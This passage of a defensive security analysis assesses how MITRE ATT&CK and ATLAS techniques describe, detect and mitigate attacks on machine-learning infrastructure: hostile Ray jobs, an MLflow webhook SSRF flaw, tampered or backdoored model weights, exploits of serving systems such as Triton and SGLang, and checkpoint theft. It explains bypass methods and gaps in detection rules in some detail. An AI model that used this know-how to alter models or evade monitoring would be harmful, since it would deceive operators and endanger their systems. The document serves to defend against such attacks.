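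The second reply is that a defender who misses the job can still detect what the attacker does next. Training a fraud model does not require reading the machine's password hashes, so a rule that detects such reads works as well on Ray as anywhere else. ATT&CK also has separate detection strategies for downloading tools and for hijacking computing power. Most of the attackers that Oligo documented wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which uses a lot of computing power for a long time, so defenders using these strategies would have had many chances to detect them.

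The attackers tried to hide their miners by naming them after system processes and limiting how much processor capacity they used. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a miner was running on the GPUs. A defender could have seen the load by measuring the GPUs directly. This supports the generic approach because that measurement does not depend on Ray.

Oligo does not report what monitoring the victims had, so the fact that some intruders stayed for months doesn't show that the generic analytics failed. The second reply is weaker for a short job that copies a model and exits, because no miner runs afterwards and the job itself may be the best chance to notice the attack.

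### Closer generic candidates

T1190 belongs to Initial Access, the tactic for getting into a network. Running the job belongs to Execution, where ATT&CK has three entries that might fit better.

Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) covers attackers who run code through an interpreter such as Python or a Unix shell. It accurately describes nearly all hostile jobs, and C0045 already uses its Python sub-technique, though for the reverse shells, not the submission. But it describes the retailer's own jobs just as accurately. It identifies the language of the code but not how it reached the cluster.

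Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007) fits hostile job submission on Ray poorly, though it sounds like the closest technique. It covers attackers who use the scheduling functions of a tool such as Kubernetes to deploy containers that run their code, often at set times. Ray can run on Kubernetes, but a job submitted through Ray's own interface normally starts immediately, as a program inside existing containers. An analyst who followed this label would check Kubernetes for a new scheduled job and probably find nothing.

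Software Deployment Tools (T1072) is the best fit of the three. It covers attackers who take over a central system for installing software or running commands on many machines. Like someone submitting a hostile job, these attackers misuse a function the system was designed to provide. ATT&CK places the technique under both Execution and Lateral Movement, the tactic for spreading from machine to machine, so it also fits how the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 used Ray's scheduler.

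The software deployment tool technique still fits Ray imperfectly. IT staff use a deployment tool to manage a company's computers, and an unexpected command from that tool is a reason to investigate, but Ray routinely runs new code from many people. A reader would also need to know Ray well to guess that "software deployment tool" meant a scheduler for training jobs.

An analyst could still record the main steps accurately with T1190 for the exposed service, T1072 for the job and T1059.006 for the Python code. Generic techniques can therefore describe hostile job submission better than C0045 does. But a defender couldn't learn from them to check Ray's job records, because none of the three is about job submission to a compute cluster.

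### CVE-2025-62593 and the meaning of "public-facing"

The ShadowRay victims had exposed their Ray clusters to the internet. A later vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, let an attacker submit a job to a copy of Ray on a developer's own computer, even if that copy was not exposed to the internet.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) explains the mechanism. A developer who is running Ray visits a malicious website or sees a malicious advertisement. Code on the page makes the browser send a job request to Ray on the same computer. Two protections should prevent this, and the attack gets around both:

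- Browsers restrict what a page can do with other sites. The attacker uses DNS rebinding, in which the address behind the page's domain name changes from the attacker's server to the developer's computer. The browser then treats Ray as part of the malicious site.
- Ray refused job requests that appeared to come from a browser. It recognised them by a label that browsers attach to each request, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. Chrome did not, because of a bug in how it followed the web standard.

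The attacker can also use the browser to reach a Ray cluster on the company's private network. *CVE-2025-62593*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the weakness as both code injection and cross-site request forgery, which means tricking a browser into sending a request its user did not intend. GitHub scored it 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed it in November 2025.

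Attackers have since exploited the vulnerability. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*, a Taiwanese weekly digest of the catalogue, also includes the vulnerability. The listing doesn't describe the attacks, so the method in the advisory is better evidence for classification.

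Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) does not fit this attack because it requires an internet-facing system, and Ray on a laptop or a private network is not one. Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) covers internal services, but MITRE defines it for an attacker who is already inside the network, and here the attacker has only a web page. Drive-by Compromise (T1189) matches the delivery better because it covers attackers who get in when someone visits a website. However, it usually involves an attack on the browser, and here the browser passes the attack on to Ray.

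The two Ray vulnerabilities thus get different entry labels. One is a disputed design decision, and the other is a bug that Anyscale accepted and fixed. But attacks through either one end with a valid job submitted to the same interface, which runs it without requiring a password. An analyst who uses only the entry labels would classify them separately and might miss this shared step.

The browser attack also makes checking for requests from unfamiliar addresses, one of the more obvious ways to detect a hostile job, less effective, because the request to Ray comes from the developer's own computer. A defender would have to look at what the job does, or notice that the developer had not submitted it.

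The two attacks also need different controls. Taking Ray off the internet, a T1190 mitigation, would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from reaching the clusters, but it doesn't stop an attack through a browser already inside the network. Updating software fixes the browser attack but did not fix CVE-2023-48022, because no corrected version was available. Requiring a login would help against both attacks, but T1190 doesn't list it as a mitigation.

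### Ray's token authentication

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication. The operator creates a shared secret token, and every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it must have the same one. According to Anyscale's *Ray security token based authentication*, programs include the token in their requests, and Ray passes it along when its own components communicate.

Anyscale left the feature off by default, and that decision received its own vulnerability number, CVE-2025-34351. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) calls the default insecure and notes that Anyscale planned to change it. A company could therefore install the version that fixed the browser attack and still accept jobs from anyone who could reach the cluster.

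Whether Ray enables token authentication by default now depends on the version. According to Ray's guide, version 2.59 turns it on for local clusters, and version 2.61 turns it on for all clusters unless the operator opts out. In 2.59, however, the Ray documentation says that the usual command for starting a head node enables authentication only if a token already exists. Otherwise, it starts the cluster without authentication and prints a warning. Ray's *Token Authentication*, which describes the feature's design, still gives "disabled" as the default, so an operator should check the setting on each cluster.

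Authentication would also make DET0080 more useful. The cluster should reject any job submitted without the token, and a scan of the cluster should produce a series of rejections, close to the burst of errors that the analytic looks for. An attacker with a stolen token would get no rejections, and because everyone on the cluster shares the same token, the logs would not show whose copy the attacker had used.

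## Do generic techniques describe attacks on MLflow and the tampering of model artifacts?

An MLflow server, like a Ray cluster, accepts requests from anyone who can reach it unless its owner enables authentication. In August 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in such servers to look for cloud credentials. Generic techniques describe that attack well because it depends on an ordinary software bug. They describe less well what an intruder does when using MLflow's registry as intended to put an altered model into service.

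### The webhook flaw, CVE-2026-64849

MLflow can notify other programs of changes in its model registry through webhooks. A user gives MLflow a web address, and MLflow sends a message there when, for example, someone registers a new model. MLflow's test function sends a trial message and shows the user the reply.

The MLflow server can reach machines that an outsider can't. An outsider who controls where the server sends a request can make it contact a machine inside the company's network and read the reply, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service, which provides temporary credentials.

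MLflow's developers had already tried to prevent this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, in which releases before 3.9.0 accepted webhook addresses without checking them. According to the project's advisory on the new flaw, which Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces, version 3.10.0 added a guard that rejects addresses on private networks. But the guard checked only the address the user supplied. An attacker could supply the address of their own public website, which passed the check, and have it redirect MLflow to an internal address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking again. DNS rebinding, the trick behind the browser attack on Ray, also worked, because MLflow looked up the website's name once for the check and again for the connection.

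Besides reading replies, the attacker could use a different kind of redirect to send commands to an internal service, such as one to shut down, but would not see the response to those commands.

One researcher reported the flaw privately on 12 June 2026, and another found it independently and reported it publicly on 26 June. The National Vulnerability Database entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026), dates from 17 August. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, and the tracking site OpenCVE (2026) lists 2 September as the due date for federal agencies.

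Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the address of every connection that a webhook opens, including redirects. Researchers then found four ways around the check, using IPv6 addresses with IPv4 addresses embedded in them. MLflow closed those in version 3.16.0. Early notices, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026), listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected, but the vulnerability record, corrected on 2 October, starts the range at 3.3.0.

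Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the security company watchTowr saw exploitation within hours of the flaw receiving its number. watchTowr told Cyber Daily that its evidence came from honeypots, which are decoy servers, and showed attempts to extract credentials. This evidence shows what the attackers wanted, but it doesn't confirm the theft mentioned in the headline or show how many companies lost anything.

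### Two generic labels that fit

An analyst can record this attack with two ATT&CK entries. Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) covers the flaw in the exposed server. Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) covers attackers who query the metadata service for credentials, including through SSRF. MITRE's text for T1190, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, connects the two by describing the metadata service as a route from an exploited application into the cloud. The entries omit only the webhook, which the analyst can describe in a procedure example.

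Detection is less straightforward. Suppose the retailer runs MLflow in a container on a cloud machine and uses AN0222, the container analytic in MITRE's detection strategy for T1190. AN0222 looks for a suspicious request, then a shell or command in the container, then a connection to the internet or the metadata service.

The incoming requests look almost normal because they contain the attacker's public web address. The internal address arrives later, in the reply from the attacker's website. The attack also needs no shell, because MLflow makes the forged request itself. Defenders would therefore have to detect the attack from the connection to the metadata service. Glexia, a security company, considers the chain of events the analytic's most useful feature, but the middle of that chain is missing here, so a team that waits for every event would not detect the attack.

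A team that alerts only on the last link, the connection to the metadata service, has two difficulties. First, Amazon's network flow logs leave out this traffic, so a retailer on Amazon's cloud that relied on flow records, as the cloud analytic AN0223 does, would miss the connection. Second, MLflow may contact the metadata service legitimately, to renew the credentials it uses for storing models. The defender therefore has to know how often that normally happens, or wait for a later sign, such as the server's credentials being used from an address outside the company's cloud.

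### MLflow-specific rules under a generic label

Defenders could write detection rules using existing ATT&amp;CK techniques, without waiting for MITRE to add more specific ones. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), a security company's guide published on the day of the CISA listing, includes rules in Sigma, a format that many monitoring products can use. One rule detects internal addresses in requests to MLflow and cites T1190. Another detects MLflow connecting to the metadata service and cites T1552.005. In a second guide, published a day later, Security Arsenal included a nearly identical metadata rule that cites both techniques.

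Like Splunk's rules for TeamCity, these rules pair product-specific logic with generic labels, which is good evidence for keeping the techniques broad. Changing the labels did not affect what the metadata rule detects.

However, the labels are little help in judging whether the rules work. The request rule in the first guide would probably miss the redirect attack, because the internal address never appears in the incoming request. The rule would catch cruder attempts, which can succeed on releases without the guard but fail on later ones.

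As written, both metadata rules seem to require a connection to match a numeric address and a hostname. The first guide's rule lists hostnames for Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and the other lists only Google's. Programs on Amazon's cloud usually contact the metadata service by numeric address alone, so the rules may miss the attack there. Security Arsenal's accompanying search queries accept either match, which suggests that requiring both was a mistake. A retailer could count these rules as coverage of two techniques and still fail to detect the attack they were written for.

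The generic controls are more adequate. Applying those for T1190, the retailer would update MLflow, take it off the internet and restrict its outbound traffic. The controls for T1552.005 would also limit access to the metadata service. Security Arsenal recommends the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which requires a session token and so defeats most simple SSRF attacks.

Turning on MLflow's built-in login would also have helped. Rapid7 (2026) notes that the flaw does not bypass authentication, so an attacker would then need valid credentials. But a login protects only the requests that the server checks. Snyk's *Authentication Bypass by Primary Weakness Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026) describes an earlier bug that let people without credentials submit jobs and read the results on some servers, even with authentication on.

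### How an altered model enters service

An MLflow server often holds cloud credentials for the storage where the company keeps its models. If those credentials allow writing, an intruder who steals them can change the models without another exploit.

Suppose an intruder has write access to both the retailer's storage and its registry. They copy the checkpoint for version 7 of "order-fraud", alter it and upload the result. They then register it as version 8 and mark that version as the one in use. These are valid registry requests, so MLflow handles them as it would an engineer's. Nothing harmful runs on the MLflow server. The serving process loads the file later, perhaps at the next restart, and any code in it runs on that machine, which the intruder may never have contacted.

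Tampering with a model artifact may leave traces in the registry, the storage log and the serving log, but each event is normal by itself. The combination might look wrong, such as a version with no training run behind it or one that an unfamiliar account uploaded.

The intruder could also overwrite the file behind version 7 without changing the registry. The registry would still show the same name, version number and path, and the storage log might be the only record of the change.

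Detailed storage logs have become more important with recent versions of MLflow. According to MLflow, version 3.15.0 can transfer large artifacts directly between a user's program and cloud storage through presigned URLs, which are temporary links that grant access without separate credentials. Previously, such transfers could pass through the tracking server. The same release fixes the webhook flaw, so a company that upgrades for safety may find that its MLflow server logs no longer record some file transfers. If it has not turned on detailed storage logging, it may have no record of who replaced a model.

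### Code in the file and changes to the weights

An intruder can alter a model to do two different kinds of harm, either by hiding code in the file or by changing the weights so that the model gives different answers.

Code hidden in a pickle file runs when the serving process loads the file, with all of that process's permissions. At the retailer, those might include access to the order database. Like other malware, the code may then start a shell, download a tool or connect to an outside machine, and generic analytics exist for all of these.

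These attacks won't always produce a clear alert. The second Security Arsenal guide has a rule for shells that MLflow starts, but warns that some kinds of MLflow model serving legitimately start other programs while installing the software a model needs. That setup may happen around the time the process loads the model, so false alarms can coincide with a real attack. A careful intruder could also keep the code inside the serving process, where it can read secrets without starting another program.

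Changed weights leave even less evidence. The intruder might adjust the fraud model so that it approves orders for one delivery address and behaves normally otherwise. The file contains only numbers, and the serving process loads it as usual without starting an unexpected program or connection. Overall accuracy may barely change. A difference between versions 7 and 8 doesn't show tampering either, because a new version is supposed to differ from the old one.

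Detection rules based on processes and web errors will not detect this attack. The defender has to check where the file came from, or test the model for the behaviour the intruder added, which is hard without knowing what to look for.

### Four generic candidates

Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) is the best match for changed weights. It covers inserting, deleting or altering stored data to influence an outcome or hide what an attacker has done. Model weights are stored data, and an attacker could change them so that the model wrongly approves an order. ATT&CK lists the technique under Impact, the tactic for damaging or disrupting a victim. That suits an intruder who wants the model to make bad decisions, but it suits code hidden in a model file less well, because the attacker usually alters the file to gain access to another machine.

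Implant Internal Image (T1525) comes closest to describing how an attack with hidden code works. An attacker plants malicious code in a cloud or container image inside the victim's environment, and the code runs when someone deploys the image. The attack on the retailer works the same way, except that the code is in a model file. The definition covers only images, and a checkpoint in a storage bucket isn't one, so the technique applies directly only if the company packs its model into a container. Even then, it doesn't cover changed weights, because they are not code.

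Whether Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) applies depends on where the tampering happens. The technique covers attackers who alter a product before the final customer receives it, so it fits if the retailer downloads a base model that someone has poisoned on a public site. It fits poorly if an intruder alters version 7 in the retailer's own storage, because ATT&CK files T1195 under Initial Access and that intruder is already inside. Treating the training team as a supplier to the shop's developers would make the label fit, but it would also make almost any change to an internal file a supply-chain attack.

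Valid Accounts (T1078) describes how an intruder with a stolen account gained access. It doesn't distinguish an intruder who replaced a model from one who only read an unrelated document. If an MLflow server has no login, there may be no account to record.

An analyst could summarise such an attack fairly by combining these techniques, using Valid Accounts for the access and then Stored Data Manipulation for the weights or Implant Internal Image for the code. This works for an incident report, whose author already knows what happened. It works less well for a defender using the catalogue to protect a model registry, who would have to guess that two entries from different tactics apply, one of them by analogy. None of the four definitions would lead that defender to check whether each model version in use has a training run and an uploader the team recognises.

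### The corresponding entries in ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) names the objects involved. Its AI Supply Chain Compromise technique (AML.T0010) has a sub-technique for models, where it explains that loading a model often means running saved code and that attackers can compromise a model with ordinary malware or AI-specific methods. The sub-technique therefore covers both harms, but it mainly concerns models that a company downloads from outside, which is also the main limitation of ATT&CK's supply-chain entry.

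Two other entries fit the retailer's case better. Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) covers files that do harm when loaded, and Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) covers changes to the model itself. An analyst can use them to separate hidden code from changed weights without calling a checkpoint an image. Unsafe AI Artifacts is still an imperfect fit, because ATLAS places it under User Execution, a technique about people running something harmful, while at the retailer an automated process loads the file.

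These entries improve the description of an attack more than its detection. An analyst who reads them learns that someone altered a model, but the valid registry call is still an ordinary event, and a process log still does not show that the weights changed.

### Trend Micro's container registry case, AML.CS0028

ATLAS also has a case study, AML.CS0028, about tampering with stored models. Trend Micro, the security company that submitted it, calls it the first in ATLAS to cover an attack path through both cloud and container infrastructure. The target is a container registry, which stores the images a company uses to start its containers. Some images include a model, so anyone who can replace such an image can replace the model.

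Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, twice as many as in 2023. About 70% let outsiders upload images. The company also counted 1,453 AI models in the registries, many of them in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a graph of mathematical operations. For those models, tampered weights are a more obvious risk than Python code hidden in a pickle file.

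The attack path has five stages. The matches below follow the two catalogues' definitions, and the case study's own labels may differ.

| Stage | Closest ATLAS entry | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exposed registry | Active Scanning | Active Scanning |
| Get in without a login | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Exploit Public-Facing Application, as a misconfiguration |
| Find the models inside the images | Discover AI Artifacts | Container and Resource Discovery |
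| Alter a model | Manipulate AI Model | Stored Data Manipulation |
| Upload the altered image under an existing name | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Container Registry | Implant Internal Image, if the image contains malicious code |

The ATT&CK column describes the attack reasonably well, but it omits that the attacker wanted models, and it fits the last stage poorly if the attacker changed only the weights. ATLAS covers that stage exactly. Its Container Registry entry describes an attacker who overwrites an image's name or tag, after which people and automated pipelines fetch the altered version.

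AML.CS0028 is best treated as a research exercise, although Trend Micro says in one place that it is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" and in another that it shows how a compromise "could" poison a model. The company's figures cover exposed registries and the models in them, and it names no victim and no attacker who uploaded an altered model. ATLAS grades techniques by how far they have progressed towards real use. It marks Container Registry as "Demonstrated" and the sub-technique for models as "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

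The case therefore shows that the opportunity is common, but not that attackers are taking it. Because ATT&CK catalogues observed behaviour, MITRE could reasonably want a documented intrusion before it adds an entry for altered models, even if the attack path looks plausible.

### What signatures, safe formats and approval each prevent

The retailer could use three controls against altered models, and they stop different attacks.

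A cryptographic signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. If the retailer signs each checkpoint after training and the serving process checks the signature before loading, the check will fail if an intruder overwrites version 7 or adds an unsigned version 8. But the signature doesn't show whether the model was sound when the retailer signed it. An intruder who submits a hostile job to the training cluster could alter the weights before the pipeline signs them. The serving process also has to do the check itself, because MLflow can register a file without loading it.

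ATT&CK lists code signing as a mitigation for Implant Internal Image, so an analyst who accepts the analogy between images and models will find it. The mitigations listed for Stored Data Manipulation are instead encryption, remote storage and file permissions. The permissions would help, but encryption does little against an intruder whose account can already write to the storage.

Safe file formats, such as safetensors, protect only against code hidden in the model file. That protection fails if the serving process still accepts pickle, because the intruder can register a pickle file as the next version. It also fails if the process runs separate Python code that comes with the model. Safe formats don't protect against changed weights, because these are still valid numbers.

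Promotion approval requires a second person to agree before a version goes into use. An intruder with one engineer's account could then register version 8 but not deploy it, and the reviewer could ask why it has no training run. The reviewer can't spot altered weights by looking at the file, so they depend on tests, which are only useful if the intruder couldn't edit the results. Someone could also replace the file after the version number is approved. To keep a replaced file out of use, the retailer can record the original's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, at the time of approval and have the serving process load only a file with that hash.

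All of this depends on the registry being able to distinguish the reviewer from other users. If an MLflow server has no login, anyone who can reach it can mark a version as the one in use, so the retailer would have to enforce approval in the deployment pipeline instead.

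## Do generic techniques describe attacks on serving APIs and the copying of checkpoints?

Once the retailer approves a version of "order-fraud", a serving process loads it and answers queries from the shop. An intruder who takes over that process can read the model's weights and customers' data, and often the bucket where the retailer keeps its checkpoints. Generic techniques describe most such break-ins well, because most exploit software bugs. They are less useful to a defender when someone uses a valid account to copy a model, because the copying looks much like the server loading the file.

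### Three interfaces of a serving system

A serving system usually has three interfaces:

- The query endpoint takes inputs and returns the model's answers.
- The management endpoint loads, replaces or deletes models and changes settings.
- Internal messages pass between the processes that share the work, for example when a model is too large for one graphics processor.

Only the query endpoint is normally public, and sometimes even that is private. The retailer's fraud model accepts queries only from the shop, whereas a company that sells access to a language model opens its query endpoint to every customer with a key. The management endpoint should accept requests only from administrators and the deployment pipeline, and internal messages should never leave the cluster.

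Serving software doesn't always keep the three apart. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, offers queries and model management through the same interface, with no built-in login. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that probably affects more than 300,000 servers. An attacker uploads a malformed model file and has Ollama build a model from it. Ollama copies part of its own memory into the new model, possibly including passwords and other users' conversations. The attacker then has Ollama upload that model to a registry the attacker controls. The upload doesn't require a bug, because Ollama is designed to send models to outside registries. An attacker could presumably send out a private model the same way.

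Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attacker who moved between interfaces within minutes on a decoy server running LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language and image models. LMDeploy's query endpoint accepts the web address of an image, and vulnerable versions fetched any address a user supplied, including internal ones. The attack began about twelve and a half hours after GitHub published its main advisory on the flaw. In eight minutes and ten requests, the attacker aimed the image loader at the cloud metadata service and several database ports. They also called a management function that required no login by default and was designed to disconnect two serving processes from each other. The request named no process to disconnect, so it was probably a test.

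An analyst can record most of this session with the two labels that fit MLflow's webhook flaw, Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) and Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005). The management call exploited no bug, so T1190 covers it only as a misconfiguration. A reader who saw only that label would not learn that the attacker had gone beyond the query endpoint.

### A leaked memory name in NVIDIA Triton

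Triton is NVIDIA's open-source server for running models built with different frameworks. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a stranger could take over a Triton server through requests that look mostly ordinary.

The attacker first sends an oversized request. Triton's error message reveals the name of a private region of memory, which its Python component uses to communicate with the process that runs the model. Triton also has a documented feature that lets a client register a region of shared memory by name, so that Triton can read inputs from it or write answers to it. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client, so the attacker could register the private one and then read and change its contents with inference requests. Wiz says this opens several routes to running code on the server, but withholds the details.

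The chain therefore combines two bugs, the leaked name and the missing check, with a function that works as designed. T1190 describes the chain accurately if the server is on the internet. Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) describes it accurately if only internal machines can reach the server, as at the retailer. The generic techniques therefore pass the description test.

Detection is harder because DET0080, the detection strategy for T1190, looks for a burst of errors, and this attack may need only one. The requests that follow are valid calls to Triton's interface. Triton's Python component also runs models in a separate process, so a new Python process on the server is normal, although a shell would still be suspicious. A defender could detect the attack better with a rule for registration requests that name one of Triton's own memory regions, which no ordinary client should do.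 That rule would need the contents of requests as well as the web log. It could be mapped to T1190 without a new entry, as Splunk's TeamCity rules are.

The controls are adequate. T1190's mitigations include updating software and limiting network access, and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported the flaws. Wiz lists model theft as a possible result but reports no attack.

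Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a separate flaw in how Triton handles internal messages, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. An attacker needs no login to exploit it but has to combine it with other flaws to run code with full control of the machine.

### ShadowMQ and messages between workers

Several inference engines, the programs that run models, pass internal messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and turns it into a Python object using pickle, a format that can carry instructions as well as data. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, developers had used this function on network sockets that required no login. Anyone who could reach such a socket could send a message that ran code as soon as the engine unpacked it.

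Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it is adapted from vLLM. To fix the problem, Meta and Modular switched to message formats that carry only data, NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a secret key, and vLLM made a newer engine its default. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had none.

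The pickle function worked as documented, but the engines used it where strangers could send messages, so this counts as their bug. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reports no attacks. It also found thousands of open ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers, but it doesn't say how many ran vulnerable software.

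The severity of such a flaw depends heavily on who can reach the socket. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. As with Triton, the choice between T1190 and T1210 also depends on who has access, and either is a fair description of the attack.

DET0080's first two kinds of evidence are missing here because ZeroMQ messages aren't web requests, so they leave no entry in a web access log and produce no web status codes. The third kind, an unexpected program, should work better than it does on Ray. Ray is a scheduler and starts shells routinely, but an inference engine rarely needs one after it has loaded its model. Some engines run a compiler during startup, which a defender would have to allow for. A team that alerts on a shell without also requiring odd web requests has a good chance of catching this attack, unless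 the intruder's code stays inside the engine's own process.

T1190's list includes useful controls such as updates, segmentation and keeping the socket off the internet. It doesn't require messages to come from an authenticated sender, just as it doesn't require logins for Ray. The network controls matter most when there is no patch. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported such a case in LMCache, which stores and reuses intermediate results for language-model servers. No fix existed, and an attacker could run code without a login if the operator had given LMCache's server an address that other machines could reach.

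### Confirmed attacks in 2026

NEAR AI (2026), which sells private access to AI models, reported that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers. From there the intruder reached the company's wider infrastructure, downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents.

On 8 November the intruder could also have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode. In that mode SGLang runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that hides data even from the company operating it. The environment doesn't protect against flaws in the software running inside it, including SGLang.

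The exploitation is confirmed, but NEAR AI doesn't name the interface the intruder used. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted on 10 November that the company had given no CVE number or list of affected versions, and had not said whether the SGLang project had released a fix. Neither the company nor the news report links the breach to ShadowMQ. Oligo's earlier finding that SGLang's repairs were incomplete makes ShadowMQ an obvious candidate, but the intruder may have used the query endpoint instead.

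T1190 describes the entry reasonably well if the server was on the internet. The detection test has no clear result because NEAR AI doesn't say what alerted it. T1190's recommended controls include isolating applications. The confidential mode was a form of isolation, but it was designed to keep the operator out of the data, not to confine an intruder to one server. T1190 also lists segmentation and narrower permissions, which are more relevant to the intruder's later movement. One of the systems the intruder reached belonged to a product the company had already deprecated.

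NEAR AI doesn't mention model weights. It serves open models, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain little by copying them. The same access could do much more damage to a company with a private model.

Another confirmed attack involved management functions. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives programs a single interface to many language models and holds the keys for them. It let users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it, and the test could start a command the user supplied. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* (2026) explains that any user with a valid key, even one with few privileges, could run such a test. LiteLLM was designed to start the command, just as Ray is designed to run jobs. The bug was that LiteLLM didn't check the user's role first, and its developers added that check in version 1.83.7.

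CISA confirmed in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but nobody has published details of the attacks. Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that an attacker could exploit it without the key by using a second flaw, in the web framework Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added that flaw to its catalogue too. Forkast notes that vLLM also uses Starlette, so the bypass could also affect serving systems without a gateway.

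For the LiteLLM flaw, T1190 passes all three tests, with some tuning. A gateway seldom starts programs, so an unexpected command should be visible in process logs. Updates and network limits help too. A defender would also want an alert on the test endpoints, since administrators use them only occasionally. If the attacker began with an employee's key, the analyst can add Valid Accounts (T1078).

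### When the account is valid

An intruder with an account that can read the model needs none of these flaws. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, reported such an intrusion in October 2026, after someone used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. But UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says a later investigation found that the intruders had reached datasets and partly built models in some cases.

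Neither report explains the change or says that anyone copied a model. Still, the later finding suggests that "no evidence of access" is weak reassurance early in an investigation, particularly when intruders used credentials the company had issued.

The use of stolen keys for a query endpoint is easier to notice than the theft of the model itself, which requires reading the file only once. Infobae describes a case that Wiz traced during a wave of incidents at AI platforms. Someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes and then made between 14 and 120 calls a day. On the fourth day they began a burst of about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours. ATT&CK's Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004) describes this well, and an alert on spending or the number of calls should catch the burst.

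### Generic labels for reading and sending a checkpoint

The ATT&CK label for reading a checkpoint depends on where the file is:

| Where the intruder reads it | ATT&CK technique | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage bucket | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Exactly |
| Model registry | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Fairly well, though the technique mainly concerns places where staff share documents, code and messages |
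| Shared network disk | Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) | Exactly |
| The serving machine's own disk | Data from Local System (T1005) | Exactly |

The registry case often needs two labels, because the file may be in a bucket. An intruder who looks up "order-fraud" in the registry and then downloads the weights from the bucket has used both T1213 and T1530, and the evidence will be in two logs.

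ATT&CK has separate techniques for sending the file out. Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) applies if the intruder sends it over the connection they already use to control the machine. Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) applies if they upload it to an outside storage service. Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) applies if they copy it directly from the company's bucket to their own account with the same cloud provider, in which case the file doesn't have to cross the company's network.

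These techniques pass the description test. Their definitions don't specify that the stolen file was a model, but an analyst can add that in the procedure. Most of the usual controls also work. Narrow permissions keep an account away from checkpoints it has no reason to read, and a second login factor makes a stolen staff password less useful. If the intruder's account is allowed to read the file, encrypting the bucket does as little against copying as it does against tampering.

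ATLAS describes the stolen model more directly than ATT&CK does. MITRE lists model repositories and object stores among the common targets of ATLAS's Collection tactic, and the technique AI Artifact Collection covers a stolen model wherever the company stored it. An analyst comparing several thefts could find them under one label instead of four. ATLAS's Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers sending the model out, but ATT&CK's techniques describe how this happens in more detail.

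Full AI Model Access, another ATLAS technique, covers an attacker who has complete knowledge of a model, including its weights. It describes what the attacker ends up with, so it applies equally to someone who lawfully downloads an open model. It is mainly useful for explaining the consequences of that access. Someone with the retailer's fraud model could test invented orders on their own computer until one passed, without the retailer seeing anything. ATLAS also covers attackers who reconstruct a model by querying it many times, which involves no file access to record. None of the generic collection techniques in the table fits that attack.

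Neither catalogue's labels solve the detection problem, because the storage log contains the same record of a checkpoint read whether the analyst calls it T1530 or AI Artifact Collection.

### What an access record can show

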